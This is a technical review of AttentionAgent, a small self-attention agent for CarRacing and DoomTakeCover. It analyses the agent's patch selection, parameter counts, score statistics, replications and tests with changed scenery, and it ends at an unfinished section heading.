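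The straight-through estimator keeps only the top ten patches in the forward pass, when the agent computes its action, so the controller receives nothing from the others. In the backward pass, which computes the gradient, it replaces this selection with a soft weighting of all the patches, so the gradient is that of a different function from the one the agent uses.

This mismatch is a particular problem when the controller receives only the positions of the selected patches. Suppose the car would do better if a selected position were slightly further left. The soft weighting then gives a gradient that raises the importance of patches on the left of the image, whether they show road, grass or the instrument panel. The gradient carries information about where a selected patch should be, but little about what it should show. A controller that also received the patches' contents would probably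 get more useful gradients.

Perturbed top-K makes the selection respond gradually to changes in importance by adding random noise to the importance values many times, selecting the top K each time, and averaging the results. In the earlier example, two patches had importance values of 1.84 and 1.79. If independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 is added to each, the lower patch outranks the higher one in about 36% of the trials. Raising the lower patch's importance to 1.80 increases that share to 39%. The same small change had no effect on the hard selection, but it measurably changes the averaged selection, so training can use it.

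However, the average is no longer a hard selection. If only these two patches compete for the last place, the controller receives the average position (0.44, 0.44), which is the centre of neither patch. It also receives some information from patches that would normally be excluded. Reducing the noise during training restores a hard selection, but also the flat steps and their uninformative gradients. Relaxed versions of top-K, which replace the cutoff with a smooth function, involve a similar compromise.

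### Semi-hard attention in a planning agent

*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, 2025) uses semi-hard attention, which falls between soft and hard selection. The weights are continuous but can be exactly zero, which rules some items out completely. A top-k step keeps the $k$ highest weights and sets the rest to zero.

The selected items still have adjustable weights, so gradients can pass through them. If a selected item is unhelpful, training can lower its weight until it drops out of the top $k$. Gradients don't directly reach items outside the top $k$. Their scores change only because all items share the same key and query weights, so a useful item may go unselected for a long time.

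AttentionAgent could not use this method as it stands, because its controller receives no attention weights. Passing the ten weights to the controller along with the positions would increase its inputs from 20 to 30 and allow a gradient to reach the selection.

Zhao applies the idea to an agent that plans by using a learned model of its environment to predict the results of possible actions. When the agent makes a decision, a bottleneck limits how many objects the model can use. The selection is top-down, unlike AttentionAgent's ranking, because it depends on what the agent currently intends to do. Zhao reports that this attention significantly improves generalization to tasks outside the training set.

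This bottleneck restricts the agent's predictions, but a separate component estimates the value of each action and may still use objects that the predictive model leaves out. The result is therefore stronger evidence for selective planning than for a policy that acts only on what it has selected.

### Selecting tokens to save computation in a robot

Some robot policies select patches to run faster. *rMuscle* (2026) speeds up vision-language-action models, large networks that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. These networks process an image as a set of tokens, each representing a part of it. When a robot repeats a task, much of the computation resembles that of an earlier run.

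At each layer, *rMuscle* ranks the visual tokens by how much their input has changed since the reference run, relative to the size of the current input, and selects the top fraction to recompute. In the tests, the top 40% of tokens accounted for about 80% of the change in the layers' outputs. When a two-armed robot moved soda bottles, the selected patches lay mostly around the bottles, grippers and arms, with fewer in the background. Their locations shifted during the task, so the system makes a new selection each time it calls the policy.

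The ranking follows a fixed formula, so this selection needs no gradient and does not learn from the robot's success or failure. The policy can still use the remaining 60% of the tokens, whereas AttentionAgent discards the patches it does not select. The system does not recompute the unselected tokens and presumably reuses their stored results. A bottle that has not moved since the reference run could therefore go unselected and still determine where the robot reaches.

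## Score, size and training cost on the unchanged games

In the ordinary versions of CarRacing and DoomTakeCover, AttentionAgent scored about as well as agents with hundreds of times as many parameters. The differences in score are harder to interpret than the difference in size, because most are small and they seem to come from single training runs.

### Counting the parameters

Tang and colleagues list 592 parameters for the key layer, 592 for the query layer and 2,483 for the controller. These figures follow from the sizes of the layers. A key or query layer turns 147 numbers into four, which takes 147 × 4 weights and 4 biases. The LSTM computes four quantities for each of its 16 units, from 20 coordinates and 16 previous outputs, and has two sets of 64 biases. The final layer turns 16 numbers into three. The total is

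$$\underbrace{2\,(147 \cdot 4 + 4)}_{1{,}184} + \underbrace{4 \cdot 16\,(20 + 16) + 128}_{2{,}432} + \underbrace{16 \cdot 3 + 3}_{51} = 3{,}667.$$

Tang and colleagues claim in their abstract that the agent needs at least 1,000 times fewer parameters than existing methods. This holds for the World Model, which has 4,733,485 parameters, about 1,290 times as many as the agent, and for the GA and DIP agents, which share the World Model's architecture. It does not hold for their PPO baseline, which has 445,955 parameters, about 122 times as many as the agent.

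The World Model's parameter total also includes the decoder of its image compressor, which is not needed for playing. By the layer sizes that Ha and Schmidhuber give, the decoder has 3,592,803 of the compressor's 4,348,547 parameters. Without it, the World Model is about 311 times as large as AttentionAgent.

The gap in computation is smaller still. AttentionAgent applies each key and query weight 529 times per frame and then compares every patch with every other, for a total of about 1.7 million multiplications. Without its decoder, the World Model needs roughly 15 million, about nine times as many.

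### Self-attention as an indirect encoding

Tang and colleagues explain the small size by treating self-attention as an indirect encoding, in which a small set of evolved numbers (the genotype) generates a much larger network (the phenotype). HyperNEAT, a well-known indirect encoding, uses a small network to compute each connection's weight from the positions of the two units it joins. Compressed Network Search stores a weight matrix as a few frequency coefficients, much as JPEG stores a picture. Both methods can produce only weights with certain regularities, which shrinks the search and helps if good solutions have those regularities.

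AttentionAgent's genotype is its 1,184 key and query parameters, and its phenotype is the attention matrix, which has 529 × 529 = 279,841 entries. Unlike HyperNEAT's weights, these entries change with every frame. Tang and colleagues compare this to hypernetworks, in which one network generates the weights of another and can adjust them to the current input.

The ratio of 236 entries per parameter does not by itself show that the encoding is powerful. If the agent compared single pixels, its key and query layers would need only 32 parameters to generate about 85 million entries, a ratio of over two million. But the agent would be worse at finding a road border, because a single pixel contains only a colour.

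The agent also uses very little of the matrix, keeping only the ten largest column totals. A much simpler ranking could score each patch directly by multiplying its 147 numbers by 147 weights and adding the results, as a single convolution filter does. When all the attention scores are close to zero, voting does nearly the same thing, except that the weights depend on the average key of the image.

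With larger scores, voting can rank patches in ways that a single linear filter cannot. For example, one patch might have road on the left and grass on the right, and another the reverse. Added pixel by pixel, these two patches give the same values as a patch of plain road plus a patch of plain grass. A linear filter must therefore give the two pairs the same total score, so it can't rank both border patches above both plain ones. AttentionAgent can, because the softmax makes a patch's importance a weighted sum of exponentials, one for each voter. If the two border patches have opposite queries and the plain patches have queries near zero, some voters give much higher scores to one kind of border and some to the other, and both kinds rank above the plain patches.

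With this way of voting, a patch whose pixel values lie exactly halfway between those of two other patches can never outrank both of them, because an exponential curves upward. A medium-grey patch, for example, cannot rank above both a black patch and a white one in the same frame.

Tang and colleagues do not compare the vote with a single linear filter that also keeps the top ten patches. Their scores therefore show that self-attention is sufficient for these games, but it may not be necessary.

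### The limit of rank four

Each key and query has only four numbers, so the matrix of scores before the softmax is the product of a 529 × 4 matrix and a 4 × 529 matrix. Its rank is therefore at most 4, which means every row is a weighted sum of the same four vectors.

Bhojanapalli, Yun and colleagues (2020), in *Low-Rank Bottleneck in Multi-head Attention Models*, proved that attention can't produce every possible attention matrix if the keys and queries have fewer dimensions than there are elements. Their example has two elements, with values 1 and 0, and one-dimensional keys and queries. The element with value 0 always gets a query of 0, so its attention is split equally between the two elements, whatever the weights are. AttentionAgent has 529 elements and four-dimensional keys and queries, so there are many attention matrices it can't produce.

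The effect of using short keys and queries depends on the task. In *Customizing the Inductive Biases of Softmax Attention using Structured Matrices*, Kuang, Amsel and colleagues (2025) trained six-layer Transformers to infer a linear rule from examples in their input. The networks failed unless the keys and queries were nearly as long as the input vectors, and achieved high accuracy once they were. Every input number mattered in that task, so compressing the vectors lost necessary information. An equivalent task for the patch agent would be to find the patch most similar to a given one across all 147 values. But a few sums of colour values are probably enough to tell road from grass and from the red and white markers.

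The softmax also loosens the restriction, because the matrix of votes can have a much higher rank than the matrix of scores. Likhosherstov, Choromanski and Weller (2021), in *On the Expressive Power of Self-Attention Matrices*, proved that fixed key and query weights can approximate any sparse pattern of attention if one can choose the inputs. The required vector length grows only with the logarithm of the number of elements. But for 529 elements, their formula guarantees this only for lengths of about 620 or more, even with the loosest permitted accuracy and one recipient per voter. Shorter vectors may work in practice, but the theorem does not guarantee it for a length of four.

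AttentionAgent needs the same few patches to collect most of the votes, so it doesn't have to produce arbitrary patterns. If all 529 patches voted identically, the score matrix would need a rank of only 1. The more important restriction is that the ranking can use only four weighted sums of each patch's pixel values. Even two may be enough in CarRacing, since kachayev's version with keys and queries of length two scored 845 with the original controller.

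### A test of indirect encoding with a control for size

AttentionAgent's high scores with few parameters could mean that self-attention is an efficient encoding, or only that CarRacing does not need a large network. Comparing it with an ordinary network of the same size would help distinguish these explanations, but Tang and colleagues did not do this.

Garbus and Pollack (2025) ran such a comparison for a different indirect encoding in *Low Rank Factorizations are Indirect Encodings for Deep Neuroevolution*. They evolved a convolutional network with 957,923 parameters to play CarRacing. In one version, a genetic algorithm changed all the parameters directly. In another, it changed only 6,980 numbers, and the program built each weight matrix from them by multiplying one column by one row. The third version was an ordinary small network with 5,795 parameters. They trained each version 15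 times, for 150 generations each time.

The indirectly encoded network scored about as well as the large directly encoded network. The small network did significantly worse, and its results varied more between runs. Some runs reached high scores, but more got stuck on poor solutions. So with a similar number of evolved parameters, evolution found good drivers more reliably when those parameters generated a large network.

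This supports Tang and colleagues' general argument only indirectly, because Garbus and Pollack's agent has no patch selection and its weights stay fixed from frame to frame. Their small network also had fewer channels in each layer, so it differed from the large one in more than its encoding. On four Atari games, the factorized version had a statistically clear advantage only in Frostbite.

### The scores of 2020

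Tang and colleagues tested their trained agent on 100 episodes of each game. Below, the figure after each ± sign is the standard deviation across episodes, and the figure in brackets is the standard error of the average, which is the standard deviation divided by $\sqrt{100} = 10$.

| Agent | Parameters | CarRacing | DoomTakeCover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score required | | 900 | 750 |
| AttentionAgent | 3,667 | 914 ± 15 (1.5) | 1125 ± 589 (58.9) |
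| World Model | 4,733,485 | 906 ± 21 (2.1) | 1092 ± 556 (55.6) |
| GA | 4,733,485 | 903 ± 73 (7.3) | not reported |
| DIP | 4,733,485 | not reported | 824 ± 492 (49.2) |
| PPO | 445,955 | 865 ± 159 (15.9) | not reported |

In CarRacing, AttentionAgent's average score is 8 points above the World Model's. The standard error of this difference is $\sqrt{1.5^2 + 2.1^2} \approx 2.6$, so the lead is about three standard errors and is unlikely to be due to the choice of test tracks. Its 11-point lead over the GA is only about 1.5 standard errors, because the GA agent's scores varied much more. AttentionAgent's small standard deviation is arguably more impressive than its average, since it means the car rarely crashed.

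In DoomTakeCover, the lead over the World Model is 33 steps, and its standard error is

$$\sqrt{58.9^2 + 55.6^2} \approx 81.$$

If the two agents were equally good, a difference of 33 steps or more would still occur about two times in three. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −126 to +192 steps. Each agent would have to play about 2,400 episodes for a true difference of 33 steps to equal two standard errors. The lead of 301 steps over DIP is almost four standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance in the test episodes.

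Tang and colleagues also ran the baselines themselves, as a starting point for their tests with changed scenery. The World Model scored 901 in CarRacing and 959 in DoomTakeCover, and the GA scored 859 in CarRacing. Tang and colleagues describe these results as within error bounds of the published ones. The differences are within the standard deviations, but the GA's average is about four standard errors below the published 903, too large a gap to be explained by the choice of tracks. The researchers used pre-trained models only where these were available, so the 859 may come from a newly trained GA agent.

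Compared with the World Model's result of 959, AttentionAgent's lead in DoomTakeCover is 166 steps, or about two standard errors. Pooling the World Model's two results reduces the lead to about 100 steps, or 1.4 standard errors. The evidence therefore reasonably supports the claim that AttentionAgent outperformed existing methods for the particular CarRacing agents tested, except the GA, but not for the World Model in DoomTakeCover.

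### Test episodes and training runs

All these standard errors show how precisely 100 episodes measure one trained agent's score, but not how much the score would change if someone trained the agent again from a different random start. Tang and colleagues mention no repeated training runs. The shaded band around their learning curves is easy to misread as the spread over several runs, but it shows the spread over 100 test episodes.

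When comparing methods, the variation between training runs may matter more. Suppose the true average scores of agents from different CarRacing runs had a standard deviation of 10 points. With one run per method, this variation alone would give the difference between two methods a standard error of about 14 points, so a lead of 8 points would be very weak evidence that one method is better. More test episodes would not reduce this error, because it comes from training.

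### Few parameters, many episodes

AttentionAgent has few parameters but needs a lot of training. Tang and colleagues report that it passed the required scores within 1,000 generations and kept improving after that. At 4,096 episodes per generation, 1,000 generations of CarRacing take 4.1 million episodes. The full 2,000 generations take 8.2 million episodes, or up to 8.2 billion frames, which is about five years of continuous driving at the game's normal speed of 50 frames per second.

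The number of training episodes depends more on how much a method learns from each episode than on the number of parameters, so a larger network does not necessarily need more episodes. Garbus and Pollack's schedule used only 640 episodes per generation, or 96,000 for a whole run, although their large network had more than 250 times as many parameters as AttentionAgent. Their scores are not comparable with the 2020 scores because they used a version of CarRacing in which a lap counts as complete at 95% of the tiles.

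Tang and colleagues do not compare the number of training episodes across methods, so their results support a claim about AttentionAgent's size but do not show whether it learns from less experience than the baselines.

### Proto-objects instead of patches

Pinto and Tavares tried to reduce the agent's size and training time. Their agent has the same general design as AttentionAgent, but selects connected regions of uniform appearance, called proto-objects, instead of square patches.

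The agent first recolours the image. A small convolution layer computes three new values for each pixel from that pixel's own red, green and blue values, and adds them to the originals. The agent then reduces each of the three sums to one bit, so at most eight colours remain. Evolution can change how the image divides into regions by changing the convolution's 12 parameters. Including the original colours in the sums gives evolution a usable division to start from.

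Next, the agent groups touching pixels of the same reduced colour into regions, and discards any region only one pixel wide or tall. It describes each remaining region by 11 numbers:

- three values for the reduced colour
- two coordinates for the centre of mass
- the area in pixels
- the width, height and area of the bounding box, the smallest upright rectangle around the region
- the aspect ratio of the box
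- the extent, which relates the area of the box to that of the region

The program scales all of these to between −1 and 1. Pinto and Tavares write that a scaled aspect ratio of 0 means equal sides, but their printed formula gives −1 for a square, so the formula probably contains a mistake.

The 11 numbers include the region's position, so this agent, unlike AttentionAgent, can prefer regions in a certain part of the screen.

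The key and query layers turn the 11 numbers into vectors of length two. Before and after these layers, Pinto and Tavares add a parametric rectified linear unit (PReLU), a function with one learned number, $a$:

$$\text{PReLU}(x) = \max(ax, x).$$

If $a$ is −1, the function returns the distance of $x$ from zero. A negative weight on that distance favours values in the middle of the range. The agent can therefore select grey over both black and white, which AttentionAgent's linear layers cannot do. This adds only 15 parameters.

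The controller receives the centre of just one region, so K is 1 and the LSTM has two inputs instead of 20. Pinto and Tavares give this breakdown of the parameters:

| Part | Patches | Proto-objects |
|---|---|---|
| Convolution | 0 | 12 |
| Attention | 1,184 | 63 |
| LSTM | 2,432 | 1,280 |
| Output | 51 | 51 |
| Total | 3,667 | 1,406 |

The agent is 62% smaller. About half of the reduction comes from describing each region with 11 numbers and using shorter keys and queries. The other half comes from passing on one position instead of ten, which one could also try with patches.

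### The rerun of the patch agent

Pinto and Tavares lacked the resources to train at the original scale, so they retrained the patch agent with the same reduced settings as their own agent: 128 candidates, 8 episodes per candidate and 1,000 generations. They describe this as halving each of the original settings. That is correct for CarRacing, where it cuts the total number of episodes to one eighth. But in DoomTakeCover, Tang and colleagues had used 5 episodes per candidate, so the rerun had about 40% of the original total.

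They tested the agents on 400 new episodes every 100 generations and reported the best result. The ± figures here are 95% confidence intervals for the average, so they are much narrower than the standard deviations in the 2020 results.

| | Patches, K = 10 | Proto-objects, K = 1 | Proto-objects, K = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 3,667 | 1,406 | 2,671 |
| CarRacing score | 888.69 ± 5.84 | 910.39 ± 1.28 | not reported |
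| DoomTakeCover score | 959.27 ± 58.85 | 930.68 ± 57.19 | 1192.82 ± 75.26 |
| CarRacing training | 97 hours (GPU) | 36.5 hours (CPU) | not reported |
| DoomTakeCover training | 85.5 hours (GPU) | 33 hours (CPU) | 55 hours (CPU) |

In CarRacing, the proto-object agent solved the game but the retrained patch agent did not. The confidence intervals imply a standard deviation of about 60 points per episode for the retrained patch agent, compared with 15 for the original in 2020, so it must have had many more bad laps. Both agents scored best at the last generation, so the patch agent might well have passed 900 with more training. The result is good evidence that this proto-object agent learned faster than this patch agent, but not that proto-objects lead to a higher final score, since the original patch agent reached 914 with eight times as many episodes.

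In DoomTakeCover, the proto-object agent with K = 1 ignored the fireballs and scored slightly below the patch agent, though the difference was not statistically significant. With K = 10, it scored significantly higher than the patch agent. Pinto and Tavares think that a single position made the task too hard for the LSTM, because several things on the screen matter at once. But the K = 10 version also had keys and queries of length four, and its convolution combined neighbouring pixels, so the improvement may not be due to K alone. The K = 10 version has 2,671 parameters, 27% fewer than the patch agent. The 62% reduction applies to the K = 1 version, which did not outscore the patch agent in this game.

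The retrained patch agent scored 959 in DoomTakeCover, well below the 1125 reported in 2020 and almost identical to the score Tang and colleagues got when they reran the World Model. The shorter training may explain the drop, or the original run may have been lucky. With only one run of each, it is impossible to tell.

Pinto and Tavares mention no repeated training runs either. They report a p-value of about $10^{-22}$ for the difference in CarRacing, but it compares the test episodes of two trained agents, so it rules out luck in the choice of tracks but not in training.

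### What the training hours measure

The proto-object agent trained 2.7 times faster in CarRacing and 2.6 times faster in DoomTakeCover with K = 1. One reason is that it compares far fewer elements. An average frame contained 12.6 proto-objects in CarRacing and 10.7 in DoomTakeCover, while the number of patches was always 529. Comparing 12.6 elements with one another takes about 160 comparisons, while comparing 529 takes about 280,000.

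The time saved is much smaller than this because the proto-object agent still has to recolour the image, find the regions and run the game. Both agents trained on the same computer, with a 16-core Ryzen processor and an Nvidia RTX 3090 graphics card, but only the patch agent used the graphics card. Pinto and Tavares had optimized the proto-object program for the processor, where finding connected regions ran better. Sending small calculations from 32 parallel games to one graphics card can be inefficient, and Tang and colleagues had trained the original patch agent on processors alone. The training times therefore depend partly on how each agent was programmed, and a better implementation of the patch agent could narrow the gap.

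Training time also depends on how well the agents play. In DoomTakeCover, an agent that survives longer produces longer episodes, which may account for some of the extra 22 hours for K = 10.

### Other attempts to reuse the agent

Pinto and Tavares' rerun seems to be the only independent retraining of the whole patch agent with published scores. kachayev retrained only one half of the agent at a time.

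Tang and Ha themselves reused the agent in *The Sensory Neuron as a Transformer* (2021), putting a new input layer, AttentionNeuron, in front of it so that it could play CarRacing with the patches in shuffled order. They kept AttentionAgent's settings, including those for CMA-ES, except for the patch size. This shows that the design can work as part of a larger system, but it is not an independent replication.

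*Optimizing Sensory Neurons* (2025) builds on that version and shows how much an added layer can lengthen training. The agent with AttentionNeuron needed about 3,000 iterations to reach stable performance, and after 800 it averaged only 383 ± 184 over 100 test episodes. A variant that applies a nonlinear function to the keys averaged 827 ± 34 after 800 iterations. Both averages were below 900, a score the original agent had passed within 1,000 generations on unshuffled patches.

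*Hybrid Self-Attention NEAT* (2021) combines self-attention with NEAT, an evolutionary method that changes a network's structure as well as its weights. Its agent did not reach the required score in CarRacing, which the paper attributes to the lack of a memory network. kachayev's memoryless controller also fell short, scoring about 800. The two results agree, but they don't prove that the game requires memory, because a longer or different search might have found a better memoryless controller.

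## Tests with small changes to the scenery

Every training episode had the same scenery, so a high score on the original games doesn't show whether an agent depends on that scenery. To find out, Tang and colleagues altered how the games look and had each trained agent play 100 episodes per change without retraining. They chose changes meant to leave the task the same and hide nothing critical. An agent that uses only what the task requires should score about as well as before.

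### The six changes

Three of the changes are to CarRacing:

- At the start of each episode, the program draws two random numbers between −0.2 and 0.2. It adds one to the red, green and blue values of the road and the other to those of the grass, and the new colours last for the whole episode.
- Black vertical bars, each 75 pixels wide, cover the left and right edges of a window 1,000 pixels wide.
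- A red blob appears at a fixed position relative to the car, ahead and to the right. The car drives the loop counter-clockwise, so a blob on that side covers less of the road.

The other three changes are to DoomTakeCover. One makes the walls higher, another changes the floor's texture, and the last places a blue blob containing text near the top of the screen, where it covers nothing the player needs.

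The colour change is fairly mild. It adds the same number to all three colour values of a surface, which makes the surface lighter or darker but leaves green grass green. On a scale from 0 to 1, the largest shift is 0.2, and in a quarter of episodes neither surface shifts by more than 0.1.

### The scores

The tables give the average score, the standard deviation across episodes, and the share of the agent's own unchanged score that it kept.

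| CarRacing | Unchanged | Colours | Side bars | Red blob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttentionAgent | 914 ± 15 | 866 ± 112 (95%) | 900 ± 35 (98%) | 898 ± 53 (98%) |
| World Model | 901 ± 37 | 655 ± 353 (73%) | 166 ± 137 (18%) | 446 ± 299 (50%) |
| GA | 859 ± 79 | 442 ± 362 (51%) | 675 ± 254 (79%) | 833 ± 135 (97%) |
| PPO | 865 ± 159 | 505 ± 464 (58%) | 615 ± 217 (71%) | 855 ± 172 (99%) |

| DoomTakeCover | Unchanged | Higher walls | Floor texture | Hovering text |
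|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttentionAgent | 1125 ± 589 | 934 ± 560 (83%) | 1120 ± 613 (100%) | 1035 ± 627 (92%) |
| World Model | 959 ± 564 | 243 ± 104 (25%) | 218 ± 69 (23%) | 240 ± 63 (25%) |

AttentionAgent has the highest average in every column. None of its three averages on the changed CarRacing is above 900, so it no longer meets the strict criterion for solving the game, though it comes close. In DoomTakeCover, it stays well above the required 750.

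AttentionAgent's losses with the bars and the blob may not be real. They are 14 and 16 points relative to its score of 914 with unchanged scenery, or roughly three standard errors each, but that 914 was probably high by chance. *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues, 2020) measured 903 ± 49 over two million episodes with ordinary scenery, and an average over that many episodes is precise to a small fraction of a point. *The Sensory Neuron as a Transformer* reports a similar 901 ± 54. Relative to 903, the losses are only 3 and 5 points, which is within the range expected by chance for 100 episodes.

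The colour change lowered the score relative to either baseline. The standard deviation also rose from 15 to 112, so the car must have done badly in some episodes rather than driving slightly slower in all of them. The bad episodes may be those with the largest colour shifts, but Tang and colleagues do not report scores by shift.

When the colours were changed, PPO seems to have driven either very well or very badly in most episodes, with few scores near its reported average of 505 ± 464. An agent that scored 900 in 60% of episodes and −90 in the rest would have a similar average (504) and standard deviation (485).

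In DoomTakeCover, AttentionAgent lost 5 steps with the new floor, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of about 170 steps to a gain of about 160. It lost 90 steps with the hovering text, which is about one standard error, and 191 steps with higher walls, which is 2.3 standard errors. Only the loss with higher walls is hard to attribute to chance, and even that is modest evidence because there are three comparisons.

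The World Model clearly collapsed in the same game. It survived an average of between 218 and 243 steps, hardly better than the 210 or so that an agent survives by making random moves, so the percentages understate the collapse.

### How the cut to ten patches could protect the agent

Tang and colleagues attribute AttentionAgent's results to its bottleneck, which prevents pixels outside the ten selected patches from directly reaching the controller. If the agent has learned not to select the floor, a new floor texture shouldn't matter.

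Even if no patch from the black bars reaches the top ten, the bars could still change how the other patches are ranked. After the game resizes the frame to 96 pixels across, each bar is about 7 pixels wide and fills almost exactly one column of patches. Together the two bars take up 46 of the 529 patches, so they supply 9% of the votes. The agent is already familiar with black because, as Pinto and Tavares mention, the instrument panel at the bottom of the screen is black too. Bars in an unfamiliar colour might have been a harder test.

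The colour change affects far more of the image, including the road borders that the agent selects. Suppose a patch lies entirely on grass and all its values rise by $s$. Its query then changes from $q$ to

$$q' = q + s\,u, \qquad u = W_q^{\mathsf T}\mathbf{1},$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of 147 ones, so that $u$ contains the four column totals of $W_q$. The key changes in the same way. If the positive and negative weights in every column of both matrices cancelled out, lighter or darker grass would make no difference to the votes.

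However, the colours never vary during training, so training does not favour weights that cancel out. The agent's tolerance of new colours must depend on the weights evolution happened to find, and on how far ahead of the others the important patches ranked to begin with. Another training run could produce an agent that scores 914 on the ordinary game but does much worse, or better, with changed colours. Tang and colleagues seem to have tested only one trained agent per method, so their results do not show how typical this agent's robustness is.

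The drops in performance fit the explanation fairly well. In CarRacing, AttentionAgent's performance dropped most with the change to the road itself. In DoomTakeCover, it dropped most with higher walls, which are among the things the agent selects when it nears a corner. Changing the floor, which the agent has little reason to select, made almost no difference.

### Why the World Model fails

The World Model's controller has no such protection, because it receives a code for the whole frame. Tang and colleagues think the scores drop because the changed scenery makes this code misleading.

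In the web edition, Tang and colleagues illustrate this for DoomTakeCover by passing the code for each changed scene through the World Model's decoder, which was trained only on the original room. The resulting pictures are a rough guide to what information the code still carries, but they are not direct evidence of what the controller uses, because a decoder can draw a poor picture from a code that still records where the fireballs are. The near-random scores are better evidence that the controller couldn't use the code.

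The GA agent has the World Model's architecture, but its image compressor was trained on the game's reward instead of on reconstruction. It scored far higher than the World Model with the side bars (675 against 166) and with the blob (833 against 446), which supports the view that training on reconstruction is part of the problem. With changed colours, however, the GA agent scored 442 against the World Model's 655, so learning from the reward did not make the compressor insensitive to colour.

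Tang and colleagues write that the World Model's score does not drop much when the colours change, but it fell by 246 points, five times as much as AttentionAgent's. They also write that the GA and PPO did better in these tests, but this is true only for the bars and the blob.

### Whether conventional methods fail

According to the abstract of the 2020 paper, AttentionAgent generalizes to the changed environments "while conventional methods fail". This is a fair summary for the colours and the side bars, where every baseline lost at least a fifth of its score, but it is wrong for the red blob. With the blob, PPO lost 10 points and the GA lost 26, and neither loss is clearly distinguishable from chance. PPO kept a slightly larger share of its score than AttentionAgent did. Both baselines scored lower than AttentionAgent with the blob, but they also scored lower without it.

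PPO's failure with changed colours also has a simpler possible cause. The baseline is a program that Xiaoteng Ma published in 2019 as *Car Racing with PyTorch*, whose layers have exactly the parameter counts that Tang and colleagues list. It converts each frame to greyscale with the weights

$$\text{grey} = 0.299\,R + 0.587\,G + 0.114\,B.$$

The game draws the road with red, green and blue all at roughly 0.4, and the grass with roughly 0.4, 0.8 and 0.4. In greyscale, these values give 0.40 for the road and 0.63 for the grass. The gap closes or reverses if the road becomes light enough and the grass dark enough. With random shifts of up to 0.2 each, the road would be lighter than the grass in about 9% of episodes, and the gap would be under 0.1 in another 13%. An agent that receives colour can still tell them apart, because the grass has more green than red and the road does not.

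Because the PPO agent's input is converted to greyscale, the colour change sometimes removes information that it was supposed to leave intact. This explains only part of the agent's drop in performance, and the World Model and the GA agent also struggled, although they receive colour. None of the baselines was trained with varied colours, which is an obvious way to make an agent tolerate new ones.

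In DoomTakeCover, the claim rests on a comparison with one baseline, the World Model. Tang and colleagues report that PPO played this game poorly, and cite other work in which DQN and A2C, two other standard methods, also did poorly, perhaps because survival alone is a sparse reward signal. These methods therefore had little performance to lose when the scenery changed. DIP had solved the game but was not included in the tests with changed scenery. Because DIP trains its image compressor on the reward, testing it would have shown whether the World Model's collapse is typical of large networks or specific to codes learned by reconstruction.

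### Separating the bottleneck from everything else

AttentionAgent differs from each baseline in several ways. It is much smaller, and its controller uses only patch positions. It was trained with CMA-ES, which the World Model used only for its controller and the PPO agent did not use. The PPO agent also holds each action for eight frames and receives four stacked frames instead of having a recurrent memory. Any of these differences might affect robustness. The GA result suggests that evolution alone is not enough for robustness, since the GA agent also evolved but lost half its score when the colours changed. The tests include no similar check on size or position-only input.

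A suitable control agent would keep everything except the cut. Tang and colleagues themselves compare their method to spatial softmax, which reduces an image to a few points by averaging. Suppose eight linear filters each score all 529 patches, a softmax turns each filter's scores into weights, and the controller receives the eight weighted average positions:

$$p_f = \sum_{j=1}^{529} \frac{e^{w_f \cdot x_j + b_f}}{\sum_m e^{w_f \cdot x_m + b_f}}\; z_j,$$

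where $x_j$ is the content of patch $j$ and $z_j$ its position. The filters have 8 × 148 = 1,184 parameters, exactly as many as AttentionAgent's key and query layers. With the same kind of LSTM, the whole agent would have 3,411. It would be just as small, it would evolve in the same way, and its controller would receive nothing but positions. Every patch in the image, however, would have some pull on those positions.

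This agent also lacks AttentionAgent's voting, so isolating the effect of the cut requires a second version, in which each filter passes on only the position of its highest-scoring patch. The two versions would have the same parameters and differ only in whether the rest of the image contributes. If the version with the cut held up better with the bars and the blob over several training runs, the bottleneck would explain the difference. If both held up equally well, a small agent that works from positions would be enough without the cut. The comparison would also require checking that evolution had not made the softmax weights so uneven that the averaging version was in effect selecting single patches.

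Another possible reason the agent survives changed scenery in DoomTakeCover is that it makes little use of the image. Pinto and Tavares found that their proto-object agent with K = 1 followed the rightmost monster and moved left and right in a steady rhythm. This works because the monsters aim at the player's current position, so a player who keeps moving is rarely there when the fireball arrives. Their retrained patch agent scored about the same, and they suggest that its controller may also rely mainly on periodic movement.

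Similar scores are weak evidence of similar strategies, and the original AttentionAgent scored higher than either. But the suggestion matters here, because new walls and floors would hardly affect an agent that moves in a rhythm. Giving the trained controller positions recorded in a different episode would test this directly. If it survived nearly as long, we could infer little from its robustness in this game about how well it selects patches.

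### Changes that the tests left out

Tang and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that the six changes "are catered to attention-based methods". They add that they did not alter the objects of interest, and that if they had, their agent might have done as badly as methods without sparse attention, or worse.

Their description slightly understates the change in the colour test, which does alter the road. But the tests didn't recolour the red and white markers at the turns or change how the fireballs and monsters look. A network that processes the whole image might still recognize a blue fireball from its shape and movement. AttentionAgent would have to rank a blue patch highly using four weighted sums of its pixel values, and if the patch missed the top ten, the controller would have no information about the fireball.

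The tests also use only one version of each change: one blob in one colour, on the side where it is least likely to cover the road, and one width of bar. Increasing each change in steps until the agent fails would show how large a change it can tolerate. The limit can't be very far off, since the same agent fails when video or noise replaces the grass, or when a second lane appears beside the road.

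### Later tests of the same agent

No independent group appears to have repeated the six tests. Pinto and Tavares evaluated their retrained patch agent only on the unchanged games. In *The Sensory Neuron as a Transformer*, Tang and Ha say again that AttentionAgent copes with mild changes, but their new experiments replace the whole background.

Sinha and colleagues tested another kind of robustness by keeping the ordinary scenery and searching for tracks on which the agents fail badly, defined as a score of 150 or less. AttentionAgent, which coped better with bars and blobs, failed this badly in about 25 of every million episodes, compared with about 10 for the World Model, although their average scores were nearly the same. On the difficult tracks, successive checkpoints differed sharply in angle and in distance from the centre.

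*Towards self-attention based visual navigation in the real world* (2022) describes the closest thing to a further test of scenery, though with different agents. These self-attention agents trained in one simulated maze and then moved to others that looked different and had a different layout. They generally coped, and agents whose patches did not overlap transferred better than the rest. Agents that received only depth, with no colour, were also competitive, possibly because mazes differ less without colour. The findings on overlap and depth concern what goes into the patches, which was the same throughout the 2020 tests.

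## Tests that break the agent, and attempted repairs

Tang and colleagues also made changes that their CarRacing agent could not handle. They added a second road beside the first, and replaced the grass with moving video or random noise. They demonstrate failures with the second road and the video but give no scores, so these tests don't show how often the agent fails. They report no such tests for DoomTakeCover.

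### A second lane

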